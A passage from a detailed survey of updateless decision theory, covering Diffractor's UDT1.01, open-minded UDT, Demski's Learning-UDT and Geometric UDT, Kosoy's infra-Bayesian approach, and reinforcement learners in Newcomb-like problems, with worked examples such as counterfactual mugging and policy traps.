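Diffractor hopes that gradient ascent will seldom get stuck at a poor policy, because a space of policies has so many dimensions that a small change in some direction usually improves the policy. The success of gradient methods in training neural networks, despite the lack of any guarantee, gives this hope some support. But in a policy trap, a small change in any direction can make the policy worse. The agent obeying in 1,024 situations does worse with a little more disobedience, whether in any one situation or in all of them together. The method therefore needs the cap on influence or a starting guess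 that already includes some disobedience.

### The unfinished algorithm

In the third post, published on 12 April 2024, Diffractor describes a difficulty with the agent's own thinking. A policy lists responses to what the agent observes in its environment, but to choose between policies, the agent has to calculate things such as how much its conduct in wartime affects the chance of war. The results affect its choice just as observations do, but the policy has no entries for them. Diffractor calls them *unplanned observations*. Adding entries would make the policy far larger, and working them out would take further calculations with unplanned results of their own.

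UDT1.01 is meant to let an agent use unplanned observations without losing the benefits of commitment. Diffractor arrived at it by applying the gradient method to decision procedures instead of actions, asking which procedure an agent should use slightly more often in a given situation. The answer is always UDT1.01, whatever the agent was doing before, under assumptions that Diffractor admits are worryingly strong.

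The procedure adds up four kinds of effect, using beliefs from different times:

- For effects on the future, the agent uses its current beliefs.
- For effects on its own past, as in XOR Blackmail, it uses the beliefs of the past self that the decision affects.
- For effects on other branches, as in counterfactual mugging, it uses the beliefs it had just before it learned which branch it was in.
- The fourth term corrects for mistakes that its past self expected it to make, such as overlooking the special power of an early commitment.

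The last three terms depend on influence measures, so where influence is small, the agent mostly acts on its current beliefs. It can break even a strong commitment, such as a promise made when one life was at stake, if it later finds that keeping it would destroy the whole world.

The agent must therefore be able to consult its earlier beliefs about situations that its earlier self never considered. In the fifth post of *UDT1.01*, Diffractor proposes computing those beliefs on demand, with thinking time proportional to the length of the question. Suppose the mugging uses a digit of π instead of a coin. The earlier self has no time to calculate the trillionth digit and remains uncertain about it, so the agent pays. But the earlier self knows the third digit at once, so in that case the agent keeps its money.

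Logical inductors are hard to use for this purpose. If nobody bets against them, traders can push a price to an extreme with a fraction of a cent, so the market can attribute a large influence to many situations at almost no cost to the traders who were wrong. An agent that relied on those prices could lock itself into terrible decisions. Diffractor suggests holding auctions in which a trader has to put down money for each situation it calls important and gets none back until the next day. A trader with limited funds could then exaggerate the importance of only a few situations. Nobody has worked out how to build this into the algorithm. The market's early beliefs about the very distant future would also be worthless, which is another reason for influence to fade with time.

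Diffractor planned ten posts, but only five seem to have appeared. In November 2026 the sequence's introduction still listed an algorithm for the eighth post. In the published half, Diffractor describes what UDT1.01 would do and reports that a proof exists, but gives neither the full algorithm nor the proof, so outsiders cannot check how much the result depends on the strong assumptions.

### Does the world obey the restriction?

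One objection is that the agent's environment may not belong to the convenient class that the theory assumes. Diffractor's general reply is that every learning method fails in some environments, and that the environments we meet in practice tend to be much more manageable than the worst case.

The restricted class is fairly broad. It includes every textbook environment without predictors, provided the agent can see its past actions, because the next observation then depends only on the history and the current action. It also includes environments with a predictor whose response is proportional to the agent's probability of acting in a certain way, either in one situation or on average over many.

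But people often respond to how an agent would act across several situations combined. An employer might hire a cashier only if convinced that the cashier would be honest on a quiet night, in a crowd and when short of rent. If the cashier would be honest with probabilities x₁, x₂ and x₃, the chance of passing all three tests is x₁ × x₂ × x₃, which isn't affine. An agent could use the affine approximation, but it is accurate only near the agent's default policy. A cashier who used it and expected to steal in all three situations would see no reason to change, because becoming slightly more honest in any one of them would not affect the chance of being hired.

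The objection is weaker against the cap as a protection from policy traps, because these bind an updateless agent through its prior rather than its actual environment. If the agent's designers admit only hypotheses with limited influence to the prior, no all-or-nothing trap can bind it, even in a world that contains real predictors of that kind. However, the agent will misjudge those predictors when it meets them. The tradeoff's merit depends on how common they are, and Diffractor offers no evidence about that.

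The restriction also doesn't change Demski's weekly mugging. Omega's payment after heads in a given week depends only on what the agent would do after tails that same week. Each event depends on at most one decision, so the mugging satisfies both the cap and the condition for outgrowing early commitments. The agent still pays $100 a week forever, because Diffractor's condition limits how often the agent defers to any one moment, and here it defers to a different moment each week. The principle of Eventual Learning from *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* does not have this gap.

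## The view that an updateless agent must be able to revise its prior

Diffractor would keep troublesome hypotheses out of the prior, which requires someone to know in advance which ones to leave out. A family of proposals called *open-minded updatelessness* instead lets the agent change its prior along the way. The LessWrong wiki describes the aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. The proposals differ on which changes to allow.

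### Becoming aware of new possibilities

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) made the first proposal, in *Open-minded updatelessness*. They were concerned with agents that commit before thinking of everything relevant. Competition makes this more likely. In a game of chicken, the first driver to throw away the steering wheel wins, so both drivers have a reason to commit before thinking properly. Macé and colleagues worried that early AI systems would make catastrophic commitments under such pressure.

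Ordinary updating cannot fix the omission, because it never raises a probability of zero. The agent needs a new prior that includes the missing possibility. Under the proposal, it asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the policy that is best under that prior, among those consistent with its past actions. Macé and colleagues call an agent *closed-minded* if it ignores the discovery and sticks to its plan. An agent can't always stick to its plan, since the newly discovered rule might forbid the planned move.

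Their main example is a game of chicken in which Alice faces a predictor that moves first and knows her policy. She gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she drives on, −1 if she swerves because it drove on, and −10 if they crash. At first, Alice considers only "normal" predictors, which do whatever is best for themselves given her policy. A normal predictor swerves if it knows that she will drive on regardless, so Alice plans to drive on. Then she sees the predictor driving straight at her, and it occurs to her that some predictors might be "crazy" and never swerve.

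Let c be the prior probability that Alice now thinks she should have given to crazy predictors. Driving on regardless has an expected utility of −10c, because she crashes into every crazy predictor. Swerving whenever the predictor drives on gives −1 against both types. So she should swerve if c is above 1/10.

Alice still isn't updating on what she sees. Suppose c is 1/20. An updateful Alice would swerve, since −1 is better than −10. The open-minded Alice drives on, because under her revised prior that policy has an expected payoff of −0.5, while swerving gives −1. She does so even though she can work out that she is about to crash, since a normal predictor would have swerved.

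In a later comment, Jesse Clifton listed two occasions for revising the prior: becoming aware of a new possibility, and reflecting philosophically on how to set priors. Neither determines what the new prior should be. A popular rule, "reverse Bayesianism", assigns some probability to the new possibility and keeps the relative odds of the old ones fixed. But as Macé and colleagues acknowledge, critics have pointed out that a newly conceived possibility can be a reason to change those odds too.

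### Taking advantage of an open mind

An open-minded agent is easier to exploit. If c is above 1/10, a normal predictor can foresee that Alice will think of crazy predictors when she sees it drive on, and will then swerve. So it drives on and she gets −1, whereas it would have swerved for a closed-minded Alice.

Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always be both optimal by its revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation. They define a second version of their proposal, in which the agent keeps its old policy whenever revising it would make the agent exploitable, but they prefer the first version. For example, if Alice considers the two types of predictor equally likely, she loses 5 on average by keeping her old policy and only 1 by being exploitable.

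In the LessWrong discussion, the person who wrote the original essay on commitment races objected that the race would start again. Agents would behave crazily to put crazy behaviour into each other's priors, and whoever did so first would win. Clifton replied that others can gain only by making the agent aware of things it would have wanted to consider from the beginning. That reply is persuasive if the agent gives the new possibility the weight it deserves. But an agent that put too much weight on predictions of crazy behaviour after one display of recklessness would be easy to bully.

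Another commenter thought Alice should have allowed for "something I haven't thought of" in her original prior. The reply was that this might make her more cautious about committing, but she would still have to decide what to do when a specific new possibility occurred to her.

This version of open-mindedness gives little protection against policy traps. A trap that is already in the prior keeps its weight whatever the agent observes, unless the agent concludes through philosophical reflection that it should never have taken the trap seriously. New awareness can also create a trap, as it did for the man with the tie, who had nothing to worry about until he heard the story of his aunt's will. In Demski's weekly mugging on a single coin, the agent has nothing new to become aware of, so it pays forever.

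### Learning-UDT and Eventual Learning

Demski would let experience have more influence. Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let Pₙ be the result of updating it on the first n observations the agent actually makes. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* states two conditions:

- *Learning-UDT*: for every n there is a time tₙ after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ.
- *Eventual Learning*: at each time t, the agent obeys UDT with the prior P_f(t), where f(t) increases over time without limit.

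Learning-UDT must hold for n = 0 too, so after some time t₀ all the agent's decisions must also be best by its original prior. The agent is then an ordinary UDT agent, apart from some early behaviour, and its prior's recommendations must eventually agree with those of P₁, P₂ and so on. Eventual Learning allows these recommendations to conflict, because the agent stops using its older beliefs over time.

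In the weekly mugging, every payment has an expected value of $4,950 according to P₀, but loses $100 according to P₁, which takes the tails result into account. No decision made after both t₀ and t₁ can be best according to both P₀ and P₁, so an agent that sees tails cannot satisfy Learning-UDT. To satisfy it in general, the agent would need a prior that leaves out offers like this one, which is close to Diffractor's approach. Demski's imaginary critic replies that one must then explain why reality contains no such offers, or else admit to "advising people to be delusional".

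Demski concedes that they can occur in reality, but suggests studying the restriction anyway, as learning theorists study environments without irreversible traps. He also suspects that an agent with limited computing power might automatically satisfy some version of the restriction, because it can believe in only finitely many links between branches at a time.

Under Eventual Learning, the agent stops paying once f(t) reaches 1. If its beliefs lag a year behind its observations, it pays for 52 weeks, at a cost of $5,200, and then refuses. If there is no lag, so that f(t) = t, it never pays, because it is an updateful agent. Eventual Learning therefore sets no minimum amount of updatelessness. Demski wants learning to be slow enough that an agent asked to pay on a fresh coin every week eventually learns to pay. A lag of one week is enough, since the agent has then taken account of all the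 earlier coins but not the current one.

A lag also solves the problem of Lizard World if Omega keeps repeating the mugging with a fresh coin each time. Once the beliefs the agent acts on include its early observations of Earth, the lizards lose their influence and the agent pays Omega from then on. But the agent loses any deal that depends on uncertainty older than the lag. For example, if the time between Omega revealing the coin and asking for the money exceeds the lag, the agent refuses to pay.

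Both conditions describe only what happens eventually, so they guarantee little for an agent with one finite run. f could stay at zero for the first million steps, and an agent whose run ended before then would count as satisfying Eventual Learning without having learned anything. Nothing in the condition keeps the agent away from irreversible traps in the meantime. Demski uses Eventual Learning to point out that UDT can refuse to learn in a way that seems bad, and does not propose it as a requirement of rationality. He leaves open whether any broad prior would allow ordinary UDT to satisfy Learning-UDT and still do well in counterfactual muggings.

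### Uncertainty about the correct prior

Demski argues for revising the prior with a thought experiment in the same essay. Suppose people follow the critic's advice to give their machine exactly their own prior, but can only narrow that prior down to two candidates. They cannot tell which is correct, but the machine will be able to. If the machine acted on an even mixture of the two, the result would be catastrophic by the standards of the correct one.

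Demski's critic agrees that the machine should find out which prior is correct and use that one. Demski replies that people are in the same position. They are still working out which prior they endorse, so they should revise their own prior as they learn more about what it ought to be.

This view assumes that one prior can be more correct than another by some standard other than accuracy. The most accurate prior for counterfactual mugging would give tails a probability of one, because the coin landed tails. Calling the coin "fair" applies a different standard. Demski's standard is roughly that the toss should look like part of a long sequence of tosses that comes close to half heads and contains no other pattern the agent can exploit.

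A reader doubted that the thought experiment called for a new theory. Suppose one envelope contains $100, opening another loses $10,000, and a long calculation shows which is which. Ordinary UDT can follow the policy "do the calculation, then open the right envelope" without changing its prior. Demski agreed that UDT handles cases like this. The problem comes from nosy neighbours, which are hypotheses whose payoffs depend on what the agent would do in worlds where those hypotheses are false.

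Another reader objected more generally that an agent cannot know in advance which updates are safe, because something in its environment might punish it for revising its opinion of its own prior, just as Omega might punish it for updating on a coin. Demski was willing to assume that no such punishment occurs to get clean results, as long as the theory still behaved fairly sensibly when the assumption failed. He hoped that an agent could accept Omega's offer some of the time, gaining something from being updateless without sacrificing too much in any one branch. The reader replied that this only divides the decisions into two groups, and that the agent must still choose between updating and not updating for each decision.

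### Bargaining between heads and tails

Demski credits Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor with the idea of deciding how often to pay by treating the branches as parties to a negotiation. The standard model is Nash bargaining. Each party has a fallback, which is what it would get without a deal. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* describes this as the best the party could do by working alone. The parties choose the outcome with the largest product of gains over their fallbacks. This favours balance, because the product is zero if any party gains nothing.

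Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* works out a shorter version of the weekly mugging with the same stakes. The agent starts with $500, and Omega visits only five times. The two branches bargain over the number of payments, and each ends up with nothing if they don't agree.

| Payments | Final wealth on heads | Final wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
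| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice. A UDT agent that values every dollar equally would pay all five times and end with $25,250 on average. Paying twice gives an average of $10,400, but leaves the agent with $300 on tails.

The result depends heavily on the fallback. If the agent would keep its $500 in both branches without a deal, no bargain is possible, because the agent in the tails branch can only lose by paying. Demski points out that the agent in the heads branch has nothing to offer in return, and asks readers to imagine the mugging as part of a larger deal. He calls the analysis "hand-wavy". The result also has little to do with learning over time, because a single visit in which Omega asked for $200 and offered $20,000 would have the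 same outcome as two ordinary visits.

### Geometric UDT

Fifteen months later, in *Geometric UDT*, Demski turned this idea into a decision rule. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on. Its fallback is the policy π_b that an updateful agent would follow. It then chooses the policy π that maximises the product of the gains over all hypotheses:

∏ᵢ (E[U | Hᵢ, π] − E[U | Hᵢ, π_b])

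In another version, the agent raises each gain to the power of the hypothesis's prior probability, so that more likely hypotheses have more weight. A commenter noticed that two losses multiply to a positive number, so the formula could select a policy that was worse under every hypothesis. To avoid this, the agent must consider only policies that do at least as well as the fallback under every hypothesis.

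The updateful fallback guarantees each hypothesis a minimum, and a trade between hypotheses can give both of them more. Suppose Omega makes two offers on one coin flip. In the first, Omega asks the agent for $10 if the coin lands tails, and gives it $100 on heads if it would have paid on tails. The second offer is the same with heads and tails swapped. An updateful agent refuses to pay on either side and gets nothing. An agent that pays on both sides gains $90 however the coin lands. The product of the gains is then 90 × 90 = 8,100, compared with 0 for refusing, so the Geometric UDT agent pays.

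In the ordinary mugging, the result depends on how the agent divides its prior into hypotheses. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying loses $10 under tails, so the agent refuses. If "Omega tosses a fair coin" is a single hypothesis, paying has an expected gain of $45 under it, so the agent pays. Demski says that the version with powers depends less on the division, but using that version makes no difference here, because a loss under any hypothesis rules the policy out, whatever that hypothesis's probability. The agent needs a principle for grouping possibilities into hypotheses, and Demski doesn't supply one.

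### Puppies and rainbows as a bargain

Demski's main test for the new rule is the machine that must choose between puppies and rainbows. The table shows each policy's utility under the two equally likely hypotheses about what people value, first when people care only about the actual world and then when they care about both worlds.

| Policy | Actual world only: people value rainbows / puppies | Both worlds: people value rainbows / puppies |
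|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 100 / 0 | 200 / 0 |
| Always make puppies | 0 / 90 | 0 / 180 |
| Make what people value | 100 / 90 | 100 / 90 |
| Make what people don't value | 0 / 0 | 100 / 90 |

An updateful machine learns what people value and makes it, so the third row is the fallback. In the first version, the fallback already gives the best possible result under each hypothesis. Ordinary UDT also chooses the fallback because it has the highest average, 95, so the two theories agree.

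In the second version, ordinary UDT always makes rainbows, for an average of 100 against 95 for learning. Under Geometric UDT, that policy is not allowed, because it gives the rainbow hypothesis 100 more than the fallback but costs the puppy hypothesis 90. Always making puppies is ruled out for the opposite reason. Tossing coins between the policies doesn't help either, since every unit of utility that one hypothesis gains still costs the other something. No change from the fallback benefits both hypotheses, so the machine goes on learning. (Making what people don't value gives the same two numbers, so the rule also has to say that the fallback wins ties.)

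If a policy cannot be improved under one hypothesis without doing worse under another, standard theorems guarantee that it is also best on average under some prior. Demski calls this the "fair" prior, in contrast to the "honest" prior, which expresses the agent's actual beliefs. In this example, the fair prior gives the rainbow hypothesis a probability of 9/19, or about 47%. Under this prior, all four policies have the same expected utility, about 94.7. The honest prior gives the hypothesis a probability of 50%, and that difference is enough to make an ordinary UDT agent ignore everything it learns about what people want.

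Geometric UDT also frees the agent from complete obedience in the obedience example. The updateful fallback is to disobey once the evidence has refuted the trap hypothesis, which gives a utility of 1 in the true world and 0 under the trap hypothesis. Complete obedience would raise the utility under the trap hypothesis to 1 but lower it in the true world to 0.2, so geometric UDT rules it out, however small the true world's prior weight is.

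### Hypotheses that can block a deal

The same protection gives every hypothesis a veto, including absurd ones. Demski writes that Geometric UDT addresses the problems raised in the earlier essay, but it does badly in Lizard World. The lizards reward updateful behaviour, so the updateful fallback already achieves the best outcome under the lizard hypothesis. Paying Omega on Earth would make that hypothesis worse off, so the agent must refuse. An ordinary UDT agent that considered Lizard World very improbable would refuse only if the lizards' reward were enormous, but a Geometric UDT agent would refuse even for a single dollar. In 2024, Demski had hoped that bargaining would justify giving such "greedy" hypotheses very little.

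Demski acknowledges a related weakness. If two hypotheses have exactly opposite utilities, any gain under one is an equal loss under the other. A policy that leaves both unaffected gives each a gain of zero, so even if three other hypotheses gain 10 each, the product is 10 × 10 × 10 × 0 × 0 = 0, no better than the fallback. When a commenter asked whether one such pair spoils the whole bargain, Demski agreed that it seems to.

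Leaving the pair out of the product would fix this case, but not the more general one. If the prior is so broad that every utility function in it has an exact opposite, any change that helps one hypothesis hurts another, and the agent can only follow the updateful policy. Demski expects this to be common when machine learning produces the hypotheses. He tentatively suggests requiring agreement only within a "winning coalition" that is very likely to include people's true values. Somebody would then have to choose the coalition, which is much like choosing a good prior.

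### The incentive to precommit

The critic's argument about precommitment also applies to an agent that revises its prior. At the start of the weekly mugging, an agent whose beliefs lag a year behind can foresee that it will stop paying after 52 weeks. Over ten years, it would miss 468 payments, each worth an expected $4,950 by its prior. Ignoring discounting, it would pay up to about $2.3 million for a contract that forced it to keep paying.

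Demski's first answer, that UDT itself might not tile, is weaker now that there is a tiling theorem for UDT 1.1. His better reply is that an agent unsure whether its prior is right has a reason to keep its options open. A Geometric UDT agent faces the same incentive to bind itself, on a smaller scale. By the honest prior, always making rainbows is worth 5 more than learning, so a machine that kept judging by that prior would have an incentive to commit to rainbows. If it adopts the fair prior instead, it has no such incentive.

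Macé and colleagues list three reasons why an open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded. Staying open-minded may take more computation, it may lead the agent to beliefs or preferences that it does not currently endorse, and it may change how other agents treat it. For instance, a fixed policy is a more effective commitment because it is easier to predict. An agent with none of these reasons would have no incentive to become closed-minded.

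### Whether the machine should ignore the evidence

In the discussion of *Geometric UDT*, Demski's reply that the even odds might express only ignorance did not satisfy the commenter who would make rainbows everywhere. Even if the odds do express only ignorance, the people in the example care equally about both worlds, and on those assumptions rainbows have the higher expected value.

Demski replied that the machine should prefer an option it knows to be better by people's true values, whatever those are. But learning doesn't meet that standard, because if people value rainbows, always making them is worth 200 and learning only 100. Geometric UDT instead guarantees that people do at least as well by their true values as they would with an updateful machine.

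Even this guarantee can have odd results when people care about both worlds. Suppose each product is three times as easy to make in the world where people don't value it. Making what people don't value then gives 300 if they value rainbows and 270 if they value puppies, which is an improvement under both hypotheses. Geometric UDT would choose that policy, so people who love puppies would get a universe of rainbows, and the puppies would be made only in a world that doesn't exist.

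Other commenters wanted to give the machine a different goal. One suggested it should match its output to the values it actually observes, without caring what it would have made after observing something else. Another thought people really want the machine to follow a good process for finding out what they value, so it shouldn't treat their values as an unknown quantity to average over. Either change would remove the conflict between the hypotheses, but only if people's values don't extend to other worlds, and Demski thinks they may.

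Demski came to think the disagreement was about whether an agent should always maximise expected utility according to its explicit probabilities. He suggested that the alternative might be justified by treating uncertainty about values as having no definite odds, as in infra-Bayesianism, where a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions and the agent maximises its worst-case expected utility. By that standard, learning guarantees at least 90 in the original example, which is clearly better than always making rainbows, which guarantees nothing. But Demski had not been making that argument himself and did not work it out.

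## The view that the agent should keep its prior about the world and learn only about reasoning

In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Kosoy agrees with Demski that no agent can both learn and be perfectly updateless, because learning means eventually acting on something like revised beliefs. Kosoy's solution is for the agent to keep its prior about physics and learn about logic from experience.

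This view treats the two kinds of learning differently because physical experiments can be fatal and calculations seldom are. A walker who eats the wrong mushroom doesn't get another try, but an agent that runs a program can read the output and then run a different one. The two-button proof therefore rules out a general guarantee for learning about the physical world, but not for learning about mathematics, provided that running programs has no harmful side effects. Mathematical knowledge is also what a careful agent lacks, since it could work out which policy was best under its prior if it knew the output of every program.

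### Learning by running programs

A metacognitive agent has two connections, one to the outside world and one to a computer on which it can run any program it likes. Kosoy has sketched how such an agent could deal with irreversible traps:

1. The agent has a prior over environments. The prior may be unlearnable, but the agent must be able to calculate quickly how probable each next observation is after any history. A prior over a small number of environments with finitely many states would do.
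2. The agent treats this calculation as a program that it can run, so its prior also works as a simulator.
3. It has a second prior, over *metahypotheses*, which are hypotheses about what that program will output. One metahypothesis might be a short rule that marks some actions as safe, meaning that they never cause a long-term loss.
4. It tests the metahypotheses by running the program. Nothing in a simulation is irreversible, so it can explore freely.
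5. In the real environment, it acts on the metahypothesis it has learned, and explores only as far as that metahypothesis allows.

Suppose a robot has to find water on an unfamiliar mountain, and its prior covers a thousand possible maps with cliffs in different places. To find the best policy, it would have to consider every route on every map, along with everything it might discover on the way. Instead, it simulates many walks and finds that those on marked paths never end in a fall. It can then search the real marked paths by trial and error, because a wrong turn there only wastes time.

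Kosoy separates the problem of traps into a computational part and a statistical part. The computational part is that finding a Bayes-optimal policy is intractable when there are traps. The agent avoids this problem by planning with the metahypothesis, which is much coarser than the prior. The robot finds a good policy for the marked paths, but that policy may not be the best one for the mountain.

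The statistical problem is that no regret bound holds for an unlearnable prior, so it isn't clear what successful learning would mean. Kosoy proposes an "opportunistic" guarantee. The agent repeats its metalearning over time, each time starting the simulations from the history it has observed. If its current beliefs make a useful metahypothesis available, the agent can exploit it. For example, the robot might come to a fence that keeps walkers away from the cliffs on every map it still considers possible. It could then treat all the ground behind the fence as safe.

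An opportunistic guarantee provides no assurance when no opportunity arises. If the agent faces the two buttons and considers X and Y equally likely, button A will lead to Heaven in half of its simulations. The agent already knew this, so it still has to guess which button to press.

Starting the simulations from the observed history also means updating on physical evidence, which Kosoy's division was supposed to avoid. This is harmless on the mountain, where there is no predictor and updating doesn't change which policy is best. But an agent that did the same after Omega's coin landed tails would refuse to pay. The sketch therefore handles irreversible traps, but Kosoy needs other tools for problems that involve predictors.

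### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

No program can predict the output of every other program, so any hypothesis about mathematics that an agent can use must leave something out. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis can't leave anything out, because a probability distribution gives a probability to everything. Infra-Bayesianism replaces the single distribution with a convex set of distributions, meaning one that contains every mixture of its members. Kosoy developed the theory with Alexander Appel, who wrote *UDT1.01* under the name Diffractor.

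In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy described an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is zero and the others can be anything, even the output of a process that no computer could reproduce. The hypothesis "every second bit is zero" is the set of all distributions that make those bits zero. A Bayesian agent would have to guess at the other bits too, using only guesses it could compute, so it would in effect be certain that the world was simple enough for it to compute. If that is false, the usual theorems about beliefs converging on the truth don't apply. An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over sets of distributions, and if the world fits one of the sets, the agent can learn and use the regularity.

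The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected utility. It imagines an adversary, whom Kosoy calls Murphy, choosing the least favourable distribution in the set. Suppose the agent thinks the probability of rain is between 0.3 and 0.45. To the agent, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains is then worth 30 cents, and one that pays $1 if it stays dry is worth 55 cents.

An agent that updates a set of distributions in the obvious way, by updating each one separately, may abandon its own plans. Kosoy and Appel therefore replaced the sets with more general mathematical objects and found an update rule for them that avoids this problem. An agent that uses their rule keeps following the policy it would have chosen at the start, so it can update without losing what an updateless agent gains.

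### Leaving the prediction to Murphy

Kosoy regards predictors as another case of a world too complex for the agent to describe. An agent can't contain a complete model of a predictor that models the agent. If it did, it could look up what the predictor had predicted and do something else.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave the prediction open and let Murphy choose it. To stop Murphy from choosing a false one, the hypothesis adds a fictional rule, the "Nirvana trick", which gives the agent an unlimited reward if it ever does something that contradicts the prediction. Murphy chooses whatever is worst for the agent, so it avoids any prediction that the agent might contradict.

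In counterfactual mugging with stakes of $10 and $100, Murphy has to choose Omega's prediction before the coin lands. The agent's expected winnings are then as follows.

| Agent's policy on tails | Omega predicts that it would pay | Omega predicts that it would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $45 | unlimited |
| Refuse | unlimited | $0 |

The agent pays because its worst case is $45 if it pays and $0 if it refuses. Kosoy told Filan that infra-Bayesianism solves this problem and at least a very large class of similar ones, and that nobody had fully formalised updateless decision theory before.

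### Pseudocausality

The trick fails if the agent has no chance to contradict a false prediction, as in the transparent version of *Newcomb's problem*. In the standard version, an agent may take box A alone or both A and B. Box B contains $1,000. Omega puts $1 million in box A if it predicts that the agent will take only A, and otherwise leaves A empty. In the transparent version, the agent can see into both boxes, and Omega fills A only if it predicts that the agent would take A alone *on seeing it full*.

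Even if the agent would take only box A on seeing it full, Murphy can have Omega predict that it would take both boxes. Box A is then empty, so the agent never sees it full and cannot prove Omega wrong. The agent can therefore count on only $1,000 whatever it would do with a full box, and it has no reason to adopt the policy that would earn the million.

Kosoy excludes such cases with a condition called *pseudocausality*. Informally, if a wrong prediction about the agent harms it, the agent must have some chance of reaching a situation where its action would show that the prediction was wrong. The condition would hold if Omega based its decision on what the agent would do with an *empty* box, because a harmful mistake would put the agent in front of one. It would also hold if Omega accidentally filled the box once in a million times. Kosoy regards pseudocausality as a fairness requirement,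 slightly stricter than the one updateless theories are supposed to need. Since real predictors make mistakes, it excludes fewer realistic problems than one might expect from the example with transparent boxes.

Pseudocausality also weakens policy traps. The aunt judged the man with the tie on what he would do if he knew that there was no fortune. If the fortune exists, he will never be in that situation, so Murphy can have her misjudge him without contradiction. Under that hypothesis he is guaranteed nothing, whatever he wears, so he may as well take off the tie. The agent in the obedience example disobeys for the same reason. Its guaranteed utility under the trap is 0 whether it obeys or not, so only the true world affects its choice.

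The drawback of this protection is that the agent refuses to pay Omega if it treats "heads" and "tails" as separate hypotheses, because under the heads hypothesis it will never be asked for money and can't prove that it would have paid. It pays only if the toss is a chance event inside one hypothesis, so that Murphy must settle the prediction before the coin lands. Kosoy imposes the same requirement on games between copies of one agent. Murphy must predict what the agent would do in every role before chance assigns the roles, since otherwise Murphy could "cheat" by predicting only one role correctly.

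A policy trap can also be built like that. If the man's hypothesis is that a lottery decided whether his aunt died rich or poor, both outcomes are possible under it, and his options are tied again. Infra-Bayesian agents are therefore safe from a trap that is its own hypothesis, but not from one that shares a hypothesis with the true world.

### Ordinary learners and Newcomb's problem

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Kosoy claims that virtually any reasonable reinforcement learner will come to take only box A if it faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly. It finds $1 million whenever it takes only box A and $1,000 whenever it takes both boxes. It can't tell from these results whether its choice physically causes the money to appear, but it doesn't need to know that to learn which choice brings more money.

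*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves a theorem that seems to contradict this. The paper studies value-based learners, which estimate how much reward each action brings in each situation and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. If the estimates become accurate and the learner settles on a policy, that policy must be *strongly ratifiable*, meaning that every action it takes is the best available, given that the environment has already responded to the policy.

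In their version of Newcomb's problem, box A contains 10 or nothing and box B contains 5. The predictor knows the probability p that the agent takes only box A, and puts 10 in A with that same probability. Taking only A then yields 10p on average, and taking both yields 10p + 5. Taking both looks better by 5 for every p, so it is the only strongly ratifiable policy. But the average reward of the policy as a whole is 5 + 5p, which is highest when the agent always takes only A.

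Suppose a learner takes one box 90% of the time and experiments with two boxes the rest of the time. It averages 9 from one box and 14 from two, so it shifts towards two. As it does, the predictor fills box A less often, and if the learner settles down, its average reward is 5 instead of 10.

The two results are compatible because the predictors differ. Kosoy's "virtually any" depends on an Omega that predicts the action itself, including any experiment, so a learner that tries two boxes always finds A empty. Bell and colleagues say in a footnote that if the agent can't randomise unpredictably, the problem becomes an ordinary one for a learner. They consider their own version more realistic for AI systems, since someone with access to a program may be able to work out its probabilities but not predict each random choice.

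The theorem is also less discouraging for a learner that stops experimenting. Such a learner only has to meet a weaker condition, that all the actions it still takes are equally good. Any policy of always taking the same action meets this condition, so the learner may settle on taking one box if it happens to stop experimenting at the right time.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In *Death in Damascus*, Death goes to whichever city he predicts the agent will choose, and the best policy is to choose between two cities with equal probability. This is also the only strongly ratifiable policy. A learner that picks the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional experiments, never mixes the two evenly, so it can't converge. A learner that gradually reduces its randomness can do better. Bell and colleagues simulated one on an uneven version of the problem, where the best policy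 is to go to one of the cities two thirds of the time. It reliably found that policy if it reduced its randomness slowly enough.

Kosoy agrees that reinforcement learners fail at counterfactual mugging, even if Omega tosses a new coin each time. Omega pays the $100 in rounds where the coin lands heads, and a learner that values each action by what follows it doesn't connect these payments with its habit of paying on tails. Predicting the agent's actions perfectly wouldn't help, because the agent doesn't pay on heads, so Omega can only respond to its policy.

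Reinforcement learners also fail at XOR Blackmail when the situation keeps recurring. Owners who pay after receiving the letter never have termites, so a learner concludes that paying $100 saves $10,000.

Learners that assign values to whole policies avoid these mistakes. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners come to use the best policy they consider. In the version with 10 and 5, a learner that tried each policy for long enough would find that always taking one box averages 10 and always taking two averages 5. Such a learner carries out UDT 1.1 by trial and error. But this takes many trials, and most problems have far too many policies to try.

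Infra-Bayesian agents also evaluate whole policies, but they can reason from a hypothesis about the predictor instead of trying every policy. Kosoy claims that when a problem repeats and satisfies pseudocausality, these agents eventually earn as much as the policy that updateless decision theory recommends.

The general theory of learning with such hypotheses has a solid mathematical basis. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) let each hypothesis assign a convex set of distributions to every possible decision. An adversary then picks a distribution from that set, and its choice can depend on the history so far. They proved upper and lower bounds on regret. The bounds don't match exactly, but they are close enough to determine which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn with regret that shrinks as a power of the number of rounds. The bounds don't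 address how much computation the agent would need, a serious omission for a programme largely about agents with limited computing power.

### Why Kosoy starts with repeated games

A reader objected that studying repetition may be a way of avoiding the difficult cases for updateless agents, which are the ones that happen once. Kosoy gave several reasons for the approach.

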